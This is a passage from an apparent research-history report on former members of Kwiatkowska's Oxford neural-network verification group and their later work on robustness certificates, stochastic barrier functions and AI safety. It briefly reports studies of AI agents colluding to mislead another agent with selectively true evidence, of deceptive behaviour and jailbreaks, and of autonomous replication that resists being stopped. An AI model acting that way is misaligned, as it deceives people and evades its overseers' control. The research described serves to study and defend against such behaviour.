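Ruan became a lecturer at Lancaster after leaving Oxford in 2019. He had moved to Exeter by September 2021, when Fu Wang, a doctoral student, joined him at the university's Trustworthy AI Lab. His most recent recorded post is at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, which lists him as a supervisor of master's and doctoral students. Its page doesn't give his title or start date. His Lancaster profile still lists him as a lecturer.

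Some of his group's research deals with the main weakness of the 2018 method, which becomes harder to use as more inputs are allowed to vary. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has more than 150,000 pixel values, and the method can't handle letting them all vary. But rotating, enlarging and shifting the photograph takes only four numbers (one angle, one scale and two distances). Searching over those numbers is manageable however large the network is.

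Wang, Peipei Xu, Ruan and Huang used this in their 2023 paper "Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks". Their tool, GeoRobust, looks for the combination of such changes that most damages the network's answer. It took a few seconds on average for ResNet50, a standard image network. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, the team found that those with more weights tended to be more robust to geometric changes, and that making a network deeper helped more than making it wider. Such networks can also differ in their training, so the correlation doesn't prove that size caused the difference.

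GeoRobust brings provable analysis much closer to the networks people use than the 2018 experiments did, in which eight pixels of a small digit could vary. But it doesn't cover arbitrary pixel changes, and because it treats the network as a black box, its guarantee depends on an unproved assumption about how fast the output can change. The 2018 method's guarantee also depended on such an assumption when the method estimated its Lipschitz constant from samples.

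Ruan's group also studied how often a transformation causes an error, rather than whether it ever does. Tianle Zhang, Ruan and Jonathan Fieldsend's PRoA (2022) assesses this probability for changes such as rotations. If 10,000 random rotations of a photograph all leave its label unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would change it. That is enough to estimate ordinary reliability, but GeoRobust is better suited to finding the worst case.

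The group's work on video includes DIMBA (2022), an attack on systems that track a single object across frames. The attacker needs access only to the tracker's outputs, not its weights.

Verifiers designed for layers that multiply their input by fixed weights can't handle PointNet, a common network for the three-dimensional point clouds that laser scanners produce. PointNet first calculates a rotation that would put the cloud into a standard position, then multiplies the points by it. The rotation depends on the points, so an attacker who moves a few of them changes both the points and the rotation.

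The 3DVerifier tool, by Ronghui Mu, Ruan, Leandro Soriano Marcolino and Qiang Ni, replaces each product with linear bounds. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 3 and 4, their product is at least 3x + y − 3 and at most 4x + y − 4. At x = 2 and y = 4, the product is 8 and the bounds are 7 and 8. The verifier can pass these expressions through the rest of the network, much as other tools do with ReLU. The team reported verifying large networks orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, with tighter bounds. The technique is a linear bounding method, like those α,β-CROWN uses, and draws little on DLV or DeepGO.

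### Ronghui Mu, the second generation

Mu took her doctorate at Lancaster under Ruan, Marcolino and Ni, was a postdoc in Huang's laboratory from 2023 to 2024, and became a lecturer at Exeter in August 2024. She never held a post at Oxford, but her academic lineage goes back to Kwiatkowska's group there through both Ruan and Huang, who had been postdocs in it.

Her research covers images, video, 3D models, reinforcement learning and language models. Like the Oxford group, she aims to find guarantees about trained networks, but she has mostly used techniques from elsewhere. 3DVerifier uses linear bounds. In later work with Ruan and others, she adapted randomised smoothing to teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning, where one agent's altered observation can affect what the others do.

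According to the University of Exeter, Mu's doctoral students there also join Lu Liu's laboratory on trustworthy and energy-efficient AI. Gaojie Jin, who completed a doctorate with Huang in 2023, works at Exeter too. Huang, Jin and Ruan wrote the textbook *Machine Learning Safety* (2023). According to Huang's page, readers had accessed it more than 64,000 times by October 2026.

Researchers have also moved in the other direction. Zhang, the first author of PRoA, began his doctorate at Exeter and continued it from 2023 at Liverpool, where he also spent a year as a research associate in Huang's group. Several others from Liverpool now have permanent posts, including Youcheng Sun at Manchester and Zhao at Warwick. Huang's page lists Yi Dong at Southampton, but Dong writes on his own page that he has returned to Liverpool as a lecturer. Researchers who still write papers together can therefore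 look like separate groups in a list of institutions.

### Large language models

In 2023 Huang, Ruan, Mu, Zhao and thirteen others released a survey of the safety of large language models. According to dblp, it appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in 2024. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), an article by researchers outside the group on monitoring autonomous systems with the help of language models, cites the survey.

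The survey divides language models' problems into inherent limitations, deliberate attacks and unintended bugs. It then considers whether methods for checking software and image classifiers could be extended to these models. It covers testing, formal verification, monitoring during use, and regulation.

Formal verification is the hardest of these to extend. Local robustness allows a small change to every pixel, but there is no equally simple measure of a small change to a sentence. One option is to allow synonyms, but if each word in a 20-word prompt has five acceptable versions, there are 5^20 prompts to check, or about 95 trillion. The verifier also needs a definition of a wrong answer, and in open conversation a question can have many acceptable answers.

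Much of the later work therefore aims to control or test language models without proving properties of the whole network. Dong, Mu, Huang and others published "Building Guardrails for Large Language Models" in 2024. A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a user's request or a model's answer and can block it. A guardrail may itself be a neural network, so it can have adversarial examples too. In 2025 the group published "Safeguarding Large Language Models", a survey that grew out of an Alan Turing Institute project.

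FALCON, a machine unlearning method that the group presented in 2025, tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. Huang and Ruan also contributed to "Interpreting Safety" (2026), which appears in the University of Liverpool's *Research outputs* and uses language models to help with hazard analysis. This could speed up the writing of safety cases, but an engineer who relies on the model may miss hazards that it fails to identify.

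A 2026 paper from Huang's group, "Lying with Truths", examines several AI agents that collude to mislead another by showing it only true evidence, selected to lead it to a false conclusion. A filter that checks each statement for accuracy would pass all of them. The paper received an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

Mu has returned to work on guarantees with a £30,000 Royal Society grant, "Certifying Robustness in Large Language Models", which is enough for a small exploratory study from October 2025 to October 2026. Huang's EPSRC grant of 2026–27 is for estimating rare failures, and is almost certainly for the same work that his page lists under the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, leads that programme, with EPSRC as a partner. Huang's team is applying the method to AI agents, studying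 deceptive behaviour and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.

Ordinary testing seldom finds rare failures. If one prompt in a million produces a harmful answer, a test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The team plans to use subset simulation, an engineering technique that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It requires a score for how close each answer is to being harmful. The tester starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 whose answers score highest, and generates variations on them that score at least as high. The tester repeats this until harmful answers become common. If there are six stages and each selects one prompt in ten, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.1^6, or one in a million, and the test uses about 6,000 prompts.

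The estimate depends on the score rising gradually as prompts get closer to producing a harmful answer. If a model misbehaves only when it sees one particular phrase, similar prompts may all get harmless answers, leaving the search no rising score to follow. The estimate also applies only to the mix of prompts the tester started with, so a rate for ordinary customers may be far too low for people trying to break the system.

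## Luca Laurenti at Delft and his former Oxford co-authors

The University of Oxford lists Luca Laurenti's doctoral thesis as "Noise and Predictability in Molecular Systems" (2014 to 2018), supervised by Luca Cardelli and Kwiatkowska. When a reaction involves only a few molecules, two runs from the same mixture can end differently, so one can only ask how likely each outcome is. Laurenti now studies how likely different outcomes are for cars and robots.

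In 2019 Laurenti took a post on FUN2MODEL, working on certificates for Bayesian neural networks. He left on 28 February 2021, according to the University of Oxford's *Luca Laurenti*. He is now a tenure-track assistant professor at the Delft Center for Systems and Control, part of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands.

### The posts and the money

Laurenti and Arkady Zgonnikov direct Delft's HERALD lab, which works on automated driving. TU Delft's *HERALD Lab* describes the main problem as getting automated cars to share the road with pedestrians and human drivers. The lab combines machine learning and control theory with models of how people think, so verification is only part of its work. One of its master's projects, on adversarial examples in image recognition for automated vehicles, is close to work Kwiatkowska's group was doing in 2017.

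TU Delft set up HERALD as one of 24 AI labs. According to the university, the programme was to add 24 tenure-track academics and 96 doctoral students, an average of one academic and four students per lab. TU Delft's *The team* lists five HERALD doctoral candidates: Steven Adams, Eduardo Figueiredo Mota, Ashwin George, Frederik Mathiesen and Julian Schumann.

Laurenti also won a grant from the Dutch research council, NWO, to verify and control systems using Bayesian neural networks. In his summary in TU Delft's announcement, *NWO ENW-M grant for Luca Laurenti*, he proposes "a shift towards Bayesian deep learning", which was also the argument behind FUN2MODEL. The announcement doesn't give the amount of the grant.

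Since July 2025, Laurenti has also directed the lab for Robust and Intelligent Autonomous Systems (RIAS) at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry (AI4I), which the Italian government founded in Turin. AI4I's *RIAS Lab launched* (2025) lists autonomous driving, robotics and additive manufacturing (3D printing) as applications. He kept his position at Delft, and AI4I's *RDE Labs*, updated in June 2026, still lists both posts. That page describes RIAS as defending organisations against security threats, but the description repeats another lab's entry almost word for word and is probably a mistake.

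Mathiesen defended his thesis on 25 June 2026. Delft's record of it doesn't list his next job, and it is too early to judge where HERALD's students go. Giannis Delimpaltadakis, a Delft graduate who isn't one of the five HERALD candidates, followed Laurenti to Turin, where he is a senior research scientist at RIAS. He took his doctorate in 2022 and wrote a 2024 paper with Laurenti and Manuel Mazo.

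### From single decisions to moving systems

DLV and DeepGO, the Oxford tools of 2017 and 2018, checked single decisions, each one a label for an image. In a car or a robot, each decision changes the situation the system faces next. Suppose a steering network leaves a car 2 cm further to the left at every step. No single step looks like an error, and small changes to the input may not affect any of them, but after 50 steps the car is a metre off course.

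Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, describe such a system by the equation

x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + v_k.

Here x_k is the state at step k, such as a car's position and speed, f is a neural network that predicts the next state, and v_k is random noise. The network may combine a model of the car with a second network that steers it. Laurenti wrote the paper with Morteza Lahijanian, a former Oxford postdoc, and three others at the University of Colorado Boulder. They point out that most verifiers look for adversarial examples near a given input, and that such local methods can't be applied directly to every state a system may pass through.

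If the noise v_k has a normal distribution, a very large disturbance is always possible, though extremely unlikely, so nobody can prove that the car will never leave its lane. The property to verify is therefore the probability that the system stays in a safe set for N steps from any permitted starting state. The weights here are fixed, unlike those in FUN2MODEL's Bayesian networks, and the randomness is in the system's motion.

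Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) note that it is generally infeasible to calculate that probability exactly, even when the system follows linear equations. Simulating thousands of journeys would give a good estimate for the starting states tested, but a certificate has to cover every possible starting state.

### The stochastic barrier function

A stochastic barrier function gives each state x a number B(x), which one can think of as a danger score. It has to meet four conditions:

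1. B(x) is never negative.
2. B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. B(x) is at most η in every starting state.
4. From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + c.

The chance of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is then at most η + cN. With η = 0.01, c = 0.001 and N = 20, it is at most 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.

The proof treats the system as stopped once it enters an unsafe state. Its expected score starts at no more than η and rises by no more than c per step, so after N steps it is at most η + cN. Every run that has become unsafe has a score of at least 1, and no run has a score below 0. If 5% of runs had become unsafe, for example, the average score would be at least 0.05. The share of unsafe runs therefore can't exceed η + cN.

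All four conditions concern single states or single steps, so nobody has to work out where the system might be after 20 steps. Control engineers use a similar device, the Lyapunov function, to prove that a system settles down. The function behaves like energy, and if it keeps falling, the system must come to rest.

These numbers fit a simple car whose distance from the centre of the lane is x metres. The steering removes a tenth of that distance at each step, so x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + v_k, where v_k is normal noise with mean zero and variance 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 3 cm). The car starts within 10 cm of the centre, and a distance of a metre or more is unsafe.

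One choice is B(x) = x². It is never negative, it is at least 1 in the unsafe region, and it is at most 0.1² = 0.01 at the start. After one step its expected value is 0.81x² + 0.001, which is never more than x² + 0.001. So η is 0.01 and c is 0.001, and the car has at most a 3% chance of leaving the safe region in 20 steps.

The true chance is practically zero. The steering keeps the car's random drift to a standard deviation of about 7 cm, and a metre is almost 14 times that. The certificate is correct but very loose, because x² rises too gently between the centre of the lane and the edge. Using B(x) = x⁴ instead lowers η to 0.0001 and c to about 0.00002, which gives a bound for 20 steps of about 0.0005, roughly sixty times smaller. Most of the research at Delft and Boulder is about finding better barriers.

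### Finding a barrier when the system is a neural network

One can check the fourth condition by hand for this car. When f is a neural network, one must prove the condition for every safe state without a simple formula for f. Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into regions and use an existing tool to bound the network below and above with linear functions in each region. They then look for a barrier that works for anything between those bounds.

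They restrict the search to polynomials that are sums of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 1 is (x − 1)², so it is never negative. This makes finding the barrier a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The polynomial must have degree 2 or higher, because a straight line that isn't flat eventually goes below zero. The method worked on networks with several layers and hundreds of neurons per layer. When the guaranteed safety is too low, the team adds a controller that intervenes only in the regions that contribute to the danger.

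Low-degree polynomials can't take every shape, and high-degree ones require a lot of computation. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), at Delft, used a neural network as the barrier in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*. They trained it to satisfy the four conditions, then had to prove that it did. Earlier exact methods for checking neural barriers had handled only 20 to 30 neurons in two or three layers. Mathiesen and colleagues instead used linear bounds, with branch and bound to split the regions further where the bounds were loose.

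Their hardest test was a non-linear model of a vehicle. The sum-of-squares method either guaranteed a safety probability of 0% or ran out of computing resources, while a neural barrier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons guaranteed 87%. Both figures are lower bounds, so the real probability may be much higher. The 0% means only that the best polynomial the solver found proved nothing. The 87% guarantee still allows a 13% chance of failure, which is too high for licensing a car.

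The guarantee also holds only for a limited time. Mathiesen and colleagues note that if the noise is unbounded, a system that runs forever will eventually enter any unsafe region, so they certify only a fixed number of steps. In the lane example, the x² bound reaches 1 after 990 steps and proves nothing from then on. At ten steps a second, that takes 99 seconds, while the bound from the x⁴ barrier would take about 80 minutes to reach 1.

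A barrier function's guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the noise. The 2022 papers assume that each disturbance is independent of the last, but a real crosswind can push a car the same way for several seconds. In 2025, Laurenti, Lahijanian, Mazo and two others published a method for choosing a control strategy when the noise distribution is uncertain, which addresses part of this problem.

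### Back towards model checking

The later Delft papers return to something like Kwiatkowska's own speciality, probabilistic model checking. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) builds barriers out of separate pieces. The simplest version divides the states into cells and gives each cell a single score. The expected score after a step is then the sum, over all cells, of the chance of landing in a cell times that cell's score. This is linear in the scores, so a linear program can find the best ones.

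The probability of moving to a given cell depends on where the system is within its current cell, so the model uses a range, such as 0.1 to 0.2. A finite set of cells connected by these ranges is an interval Markov decision process, which probabilistic model checking can analyse directly. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) explains how barrier functions relate to these finite models. Researchers had mostly treated them as competing approaches. The 2023 preprint lists Laurenti and Lahijanian as equal contributors.

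The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, a long-standing problem. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with six has a trillion. Mathiesen writes in his thesis, *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* (2026), that existing methods either scale badly or give bounds too loose to use. His solutions include barriers that approach the best possible one as the cells shrink, algorithms that run on parallel hardware, and a more compact model that records which variables affect each other. He still describes the practical use of formal verification on real systems as "severely limited".

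Barrier functions also don't show that a system will reach its goal, since a car that never moves can be safe. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, certify that a system will reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. Their certificate is a function R(x, i) that, apart from small allowances for error, never overestimates the probability of success from state x with i steps left. It depends on i because a car 10 metres from its goal may well get there in 20 steps but almost certainly not in one.

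The method works backwards from the goal and subtracts the allowances at the end. If R is at least 0.95 in every starting state, and the allowances are 0.01 for the target and unsafe regions and 0.001 for each of 20 steps, the chance of success is at least 0.95 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.92. This kind of guarantee can have an unlimited horizon, because the task ends when the system reaches its goal.

For R, Mazouz and colleagues returned to polynomials. They argue that neural certificates often need large networks, while verification tools can handle only simple ones. Solvers for sums of squares have also become more reliable since 2022. Two researchers from a leading group in neural network verification thus chose this design partly to avoid having to verify a network. The paper assumes that the system itself follows polynomial equations, so a system driven by a neural network would still need bounds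 like those of 2022.

### Patane, Wicker, Lahijanian and Paoletti

Four other people from Kwiatkowska's group have written with Laurenti since he left, and all of them now work at universities.

| | Time at Oxford | Funding there | Later university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Patane | Doctorate 2017–21, postdoc 2020–21 | Marie Curie fellowship, then FUN2MODEL | Trinity College Dublin |
| Matthew Wicker | Doctorate 2018–22, postdoc 2021–22 | FUN2MODEL (as a postdoc) | Imperial College London |
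| Morteza Lahijanian | Postdoc 2015–18 | Mobile Autonomy grant and VERIWARE | Colorado Boulder |
| Nicola Paoletti | Postdoc 2014–16 | VERIWARE and VERIPACE | King's College London |

Wicker wrote his thesis on the adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks and has continued to work on closely related problems. TU Delft's page *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti* lists a 2025 paper, "Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks", by Wicker, Patane, Laurenti and Kwiatkowska. The same four wrote the 2020 paper on probabilistic safety, and they are continuing that work from different universities.

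Patane's thesis was about Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a value together with a margin of uncertainty, which widens farther from the data. Many neural networks with random weights behave like Gaussian processes as their layers become infinitely wide, but for real networks, which are finite, the match is only approximate. TU Delft's *Team Luca Laurenti* lists among its 2026 publications a 52-page article by Adams, Patane, Lahijanian and Laurenti that approximates finite networks by mixtures of Gaussian processes, with provable limits on the error. The article also uses the approximation to choose a prior, the distribution over a Bayesian network's weights before it sees any data. Patane and Laurenti also co-wrote a 2024 paper on metal fatigue, in which a Bayesian network predicts how much repeated stress a part with defects can bear.

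Lahijanian works in Boulder's aerospace engineering department and is Laurenti's most frequent collaborator among the four. Rayan Mazouz, also at Boulder, is first author of three of their joint papers.

VERIPACE was the smaller grant for the pacemaker research that followed from VERIWARE. Paoletti left Oxford before the group published on neural networks, but he later joined the work on Bayesian neural networks that predict how a physical system will respond to a controller. A journal version by Wicker, Laurenti, Patane, Paoletti, Abate and Kwiatkowska, "Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks", appeared in 2024. Laurenti's interest in dynamical systems therefore began at Oxford, although barrier functions became central to his work only at Delft.

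### A line of descent or a network of equals

This section mentions nine joint papers from 2022 to 2026, counting the 2023 preprint and its journal version as one. Kwiatkowska co-wrote two, both on Bayesian neural networks, and Lahijanian co-wrote six others. So the Bayesian research follows a line of academic descent, with Kwiatkowska's former students and postdocs still publishing with her on a problem they started together. The research on barrier functions looks much more like a partnership between two professors of similar standing, each with his own students.

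Laurenti's partnership with Lahijanian doesn't fit neatly into an academic lineage. They overlapped at Oxford, where Laurenti was a student and Lahijanian a postdoc, but Lahijanian took his doctorate elsewhere. The barrier function came from control theory, and neither DLV nor DeepGO used one. Both men share with Kwiatkowska an older interest in computing the probability that a system with random behaviour will do what it should. Laurenti had that interest when he studied molecules as a student, before he published on neural networks.

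The five researchers are better described as two overlapping groups than as a network of equals. Laurenti and Patane belong to both groups. Wicker and Paoletti appear only on papers that Kwiatkowska also co-wrote, and neither appears with Lahijanian. Laurenti is an author of all nine papers, partly because most of them come from his own publication lists, which would make anyone look central.

The next generation's academic lineage is even more mixed. Delft's record of Mathiesen's thesis lists Laurenti as co-promotor, a second supervisor in the Dutch system. The promotors were Simeon Calvert, who works on transport, and Mazo, from control engineering. A chart tracing Mathiesen to Oxford through Laurenti would be accurate but would omit both promotors.

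## Alumni in frontier AI laboratories and safety organisations

Most people from Kwiatkowska's group whose later jobs are on record became academics after leaving Oxford, including Laurenti, Huang and Ruan. Two others seem to have gone into frontier AI. Hjalmar Wijk is Chief Scientist at METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI agents. Clare Lyle is probably at Google DeepMind, a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable general AI systems). Neither specialised in verifying neural networks. The clearest case of a frontier laboratory using someone's verification skills comes from Kumar's group in Engineering Science.

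### Where twenty people went

In November 2025, the University of Oxford's list of Kwiatkowska's past students and research fellows included 21 people who had left in 2017 or later. The table shows the latest employers on record by October 2026 for 20 of them. It omits Max Whitby, who wrote his thesis on chemical reaction networks.

| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 10 | Huang, Lahijanian, Laurenti, Patane, Ruan, Wicker, Min Wu, Rui Yan, Pian Yu, Xiyue Zhang |
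| Frontier laboratories | 1 (probable) | Lyle |
| Safety organisations | 1 | Wijk |
| Other firms | None found | |
| Not checked | 8 | Benussi, Falconmore, Gourdeau, La Malfa, Olejnik, Svorenova, Benjie Wang, Zbrzezny |

The count doesn't cover the present jobs of people marked "Not checked", though these may be easy to find. Svorenova may not belong in the table, because the list links her only to VERIWARE and the robotics grant and doesn't show whether she worked on machine learning. Rajarshi Roy isn't in the table because the list still had him as a current postdoc, although he had joined Huang's group by then. Adding him would bring the number of academics to eleven.

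If Lyle is at DeepMind, between 2 and 10 of the 20 people work in frontier laboratories or safety organisations, depending on where the eight unchecked people went. The twelve known cases aren't a fair sample, because all ten academics had held a postdoctoral post in Kwiatkowska's group, a normal step towards a university career, while Wijk and Lyle had not. Six of the eight unchecked people also left as doctoral students without taking such a post, so they may be less likely to have become academics than the table suggests.

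Some of them also worked on subjects that would interest companies building language models. According to CORDIS, Emanuele La Malfa's thesis was on robustness in natural language processing, and Rhiannon Falconmore's was on using explanations and uncertainty to make AI applications safe. Elias Benussi co-wrote a 2021 paper on occupational bias in popular generative language models.

A person's employer also doesn't reliably indicate what they work on. Huang counts as an academic, but the Alignment Project funds him to estimate how often AI agents fail, while someone at a frontier laboratory may do no safety research.

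### The academics who kept verifying

Min Wu has continued to work on neural network verification. In *Min Wu PhD*, she describes herself as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford, where she works with Clark Barrett and is affiliated with the university's Center for AI Safety. Barrett helped develop Reluplex, a former rival of DLV, the tool Wu worked on as a student. In 2024 she co-authored Marabou 2.0, a verifier from a team that includes Barrett and Guy Katz.

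Part of her research uses proofs to produce explanations. In VeriX (2023), Wu and two colleagues look for a set of inputs that is enough to guarantee a network's answer, however the other inputs change within a given limit. Suppose a loan model approves anyone whose score, 3a + b + c, is at least 3, where a, b and c each lie between 0 and 1. For an applicant with a = 1, the score can't fall below 3 whatever b and c are, so a alone explains the approval. This is clear from the formula, but proving that the other inputs don't matter in a neural network requires a verifier.

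Wu also co-wrote a 2026 paper on verifying transformers, the type of network used in large language models. This brings the research closer to the systems that frontier laboratories build, though a proof about a small transformer doesn't carry over to a large one.

Xiyue Zhang, who developed PREMAP, is a lecturer at the University of Bristol, according to the university's *Dr Xiyue Zhang*. She still works on verification and testing, and the university lists among her interests foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

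Two others came to Oxford from control engineering and have returned to related problems. Rui Yan held an Oxford post from March 2021 to June 2024, according to Yan's own *Rui Yan(闫芮)*, and is now an associate professor at Beihang University in China. Yan still studies games with neural perception, which FUN2MODEL funded, but the 2026 papers that Beihang lists include work on robot surveillance and capture-the-flag games, which is closer to Yan's earlier research on pursuit. Pian Yu left Oxford in October 2024 and became a lecturer in robotics and AI at University College London.

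### Hjalmar Wijk and METR

Wijk began a doctorate with Kwiatkowska in 2020. The University of Oxford's *Hannes Wijk* gives his leaving date as 1 November 2022, and according to METR's *Hjalmar Wijk*, he withdrew to join METR.

Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, study decisions made with incomplete knowledge of the world. A credal Bayesian network is a diagram like those in FUN2MODEL's causal research, except that some of its probabilities are known only to lie within a range. Given such a network and a decision rule, the method computes an upper bound on the probability of a bad outcome that holds for every combination of probabilities within the ranges.

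Their example is an imaginary disease with three strains, only one of them severe. At most 10% of patients have the severe strain. Their tests are positive half the time, and their chance of showing symptoms is between 40% and 80%. A rule gives an expensive treatment if the test and the symptoms agree (both present or both absent), because that is unlikely with the milder strains. The danger is that the rule denies treatment to someone with the severe strain.

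If v is the chance of symptoms, the rule wrongly denies treatment to a severe case with probability

0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v = 0.5.

The first term covers positive tests without symptoms, and the second covers negative tests with symptoms. The value of v cancels out, so the worst case over all patients is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The method gives 0.07 instead. Finding the exact worst case is intractable for large networks, so Wijk and colleagues drop the requirement that v be the same everywhere. The method sets v to 0.4 for patients with a positive test, which denies treatment to 60% of them, and to 0.8 for those with a negative test, which denies treatment to 80%. The average is 70%, and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Without that requirement, the problem includes every real possibility and some impossible ones, so its maximum can't be lower than the true one.

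The bounds were usually tighter than in this example. On 768 test questions with known exact answers, the bound exceeded the exact answer by 0.0018 on average. Computing it took about 8 milliseconds, including preparation, compared with 626 milliseconds for the exact method. On a network of 70 variables, the whole calculation took about five minutes, while the exact method and the leading approximate method both ran out of memory.

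This proof concerns a decision rule in its environment. The rule could be a neural network, but the method takes its decisions as given and adds them to the diagram as a variable. Wijk and colleagues criticise Reluplex and DeepGO for leaving out the environment.

The paper's funding came from FUN2MODEL and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Wijk worked there on AI risk and strategy, and also worked at the Centre on Long-Term Risk, another organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. METR's biography gives no dates for either job, so they may not have come before his doctorate. But the institute's support for the 2022 paper shows that he had a connection to the AI safety community while he was still at Oxford. He probably brought an interest in AI risk to Kwiatkowska's group rather than acquiring it by learning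 verification there.

At METR, Wijk works on threat modelling, working out which abilities would make an AI system catastrophically dangerous and therefore need testing. One of his posts on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, proposes a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the point at which a model could keep copies of itself running and cope with attempts to stop it. He describes the post as a rough attempt at something more concrete. His Oxford training may help, because verification also requires an exact statement of the bad outcome.

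METR collects a different kind of evidence, which does not require a proof about a network. It describes its research as measuring what AI agents can do on a computer and, more recently, assessing whether they might act against people's intentions and whether anyone could detect and contain such behaviour. In an older job advert, METR asked researchers to design tasks, compare models with skilled humans, and find out how much a model's results depend on how testers prompt and equip it.

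The main difference is that testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while the credal method gives an upper bound on how often something goes wrong. A model that fails a dangerous task in testing might still have completed it with a better prompt or better tools. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, and the credal method can provide one because someone has written down every relevant variable and a range for each probability. Nobody has a comparable model of everything an AI agent might do on the internet.

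METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It does not accept funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

### Clare Lyle and learning dynamics

Lyle had worked on verification before she moved to a frontier laboratory, but her background was mainly in machine-learning theory. Kwiatkowska was one of her supervisors, and the University of Oxford's *Clare Lyle* lists FUN2MODEL as a project she completed. She also co-wrote the 2021 paper with Benjie Wang on guarantees for decision rules. Her other supervisor was Yarin Gal, who leads the machine-learning group OATML at Oxford. OATML's *Clare Lyle*, on the group's website, describes her interests as the theoretical foundations of machine learning. She had already worked at Google Brain on the theory of reinforcement learning.

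In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) asks why neural networks do well on data they haven't seen, and looks for answers in how they change during training. In reinforcement learning, a network usually has to predict future rewards, and the right predictions change as the agent gets better at its task. Lyle found that the network can gradually lose the ability to learn new predictions, a problem she calls capacity loss, and proposed a change to the training procedure to reduce it.

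In the thesis, Lyle proves PAC-Bayesian bounds for neural networks, including those whose output stays the same when the input is reordered or rotated. Huang's group also worked on PAC-Bayesian bounds. Lyle's bounds concern average performance, not every input in a set. None of the thesis's main chapters is about verifying a trained network, and Lyle thanks both supervisors for "the freedom to set my own research direction".

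The evidence that Clare Lyle went to DeepMind is good but indirect. She thanks many people there in her thesis. ML Anthology's *Lyle, Clare* lists a 2023 paper on using vision-language models to generate rewards, whose 24 authors include well-known DeepMind researchers such as Volodymyr Mnih and Tom Schaul. None of these records gives her employer. If she is there, DeepMind much more likely hired her for her work on how networks learn than for anything related to verification.

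### Verification inside DeepMind

The count of twenty excludes the Engineering Science alumni because they are not on Kwiatkowska's list. Leonard Berrada took his doctorate at Oxford under Andrew Zisserman and Kumar. On his website, he describes himself as a research scientist in DeepMind's "robust and verified AI team" and lists verification as one of his interests. The site was online in August 2025, but the first paper it features is from 2022, so his job may have changed.

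Rudy Bunel, first author on the branch-and-bound papers, almost certainly went to DeepMind too, though no record of his employer was found. dblp lists several verification papers from 2021 that he wrote with Kumar and DeepMind's Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, some of them also with Kohli or Torr. Entries for 2024 and 2025 in rankdblp, another publication index, show him still writing with Dvijotham, Kohli and Sven Gowal, another DeepMind researcher.

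One of the 2021 papers, "Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition", directly continues the Oxford work. Most of the earlier method's running time went to solving linear programs. Lagrangian decomposition splits a problem into parts that are easy to solve separately, then penalises any differences between the parts in the values they share.

The idea also works on the small example used earlier, y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x for x between −1 and 1. Bounding the two terms separately gave a lower bound of −0.5. We can instead call the value of x in the first term x₁ and in the second x₂, and add p × (x₂ − x₁) to the sum. This addition is zero when x₁ = x₂, so it doesn't change any real value of y. The first term becomes ReLU(x₁) − p × x₁ and the second becomes (p − 0.5) × x₂. Their minimums add up to −0.5 with p = 0, −0.25 with p = 0.25, and 0 with p = 0.5,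 which is the true minimum. Every value of p gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting p whenever it runs out of time. A real network is split between layers, and a graphics processor can solve many of the resulting small problems at once.

Bunel, Berrada, Kumar and five colleagues also wrote a paper on verifying probabilistic specifications. These limit the probability of an output rather than ruling it out, much as P_safe does for a Bayesian neural network. Kwiatkowska's group and DeepMind were therefore working on similar questions at about the same time, using different mathematics.

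Berrada and Bunel used their verification skills at DeepMind, at least at first. DeepMind (2019) had named formal verification as one of three ways to find and remove faults in learned models, alongside adversarial testing and robust learning. It had a team for this work and, through Kohli, an existing collaboration with Oxford. Berrada and Bunel were chosen as examples because of their links to DeepMind, so they don't show what share of Kumar and Torr's students went there.

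More recently the company has sought expertise in formal methods for a different purpose. DeepMind advertised for a research scientist in "Verified Code Generation" with four years' experience in fields such as software verification, plus a year with a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof). The advert had closed by July 2026. Such work aims to prove that the code a model writes is correct. This is far easier than proving something about the model, because a program has instructions a verifier can analyse and often a clear statement of what it should do. The job would suit someone with Kroening's training better than someone whose doctorate was on bounding ReLUs.

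### Abate's group

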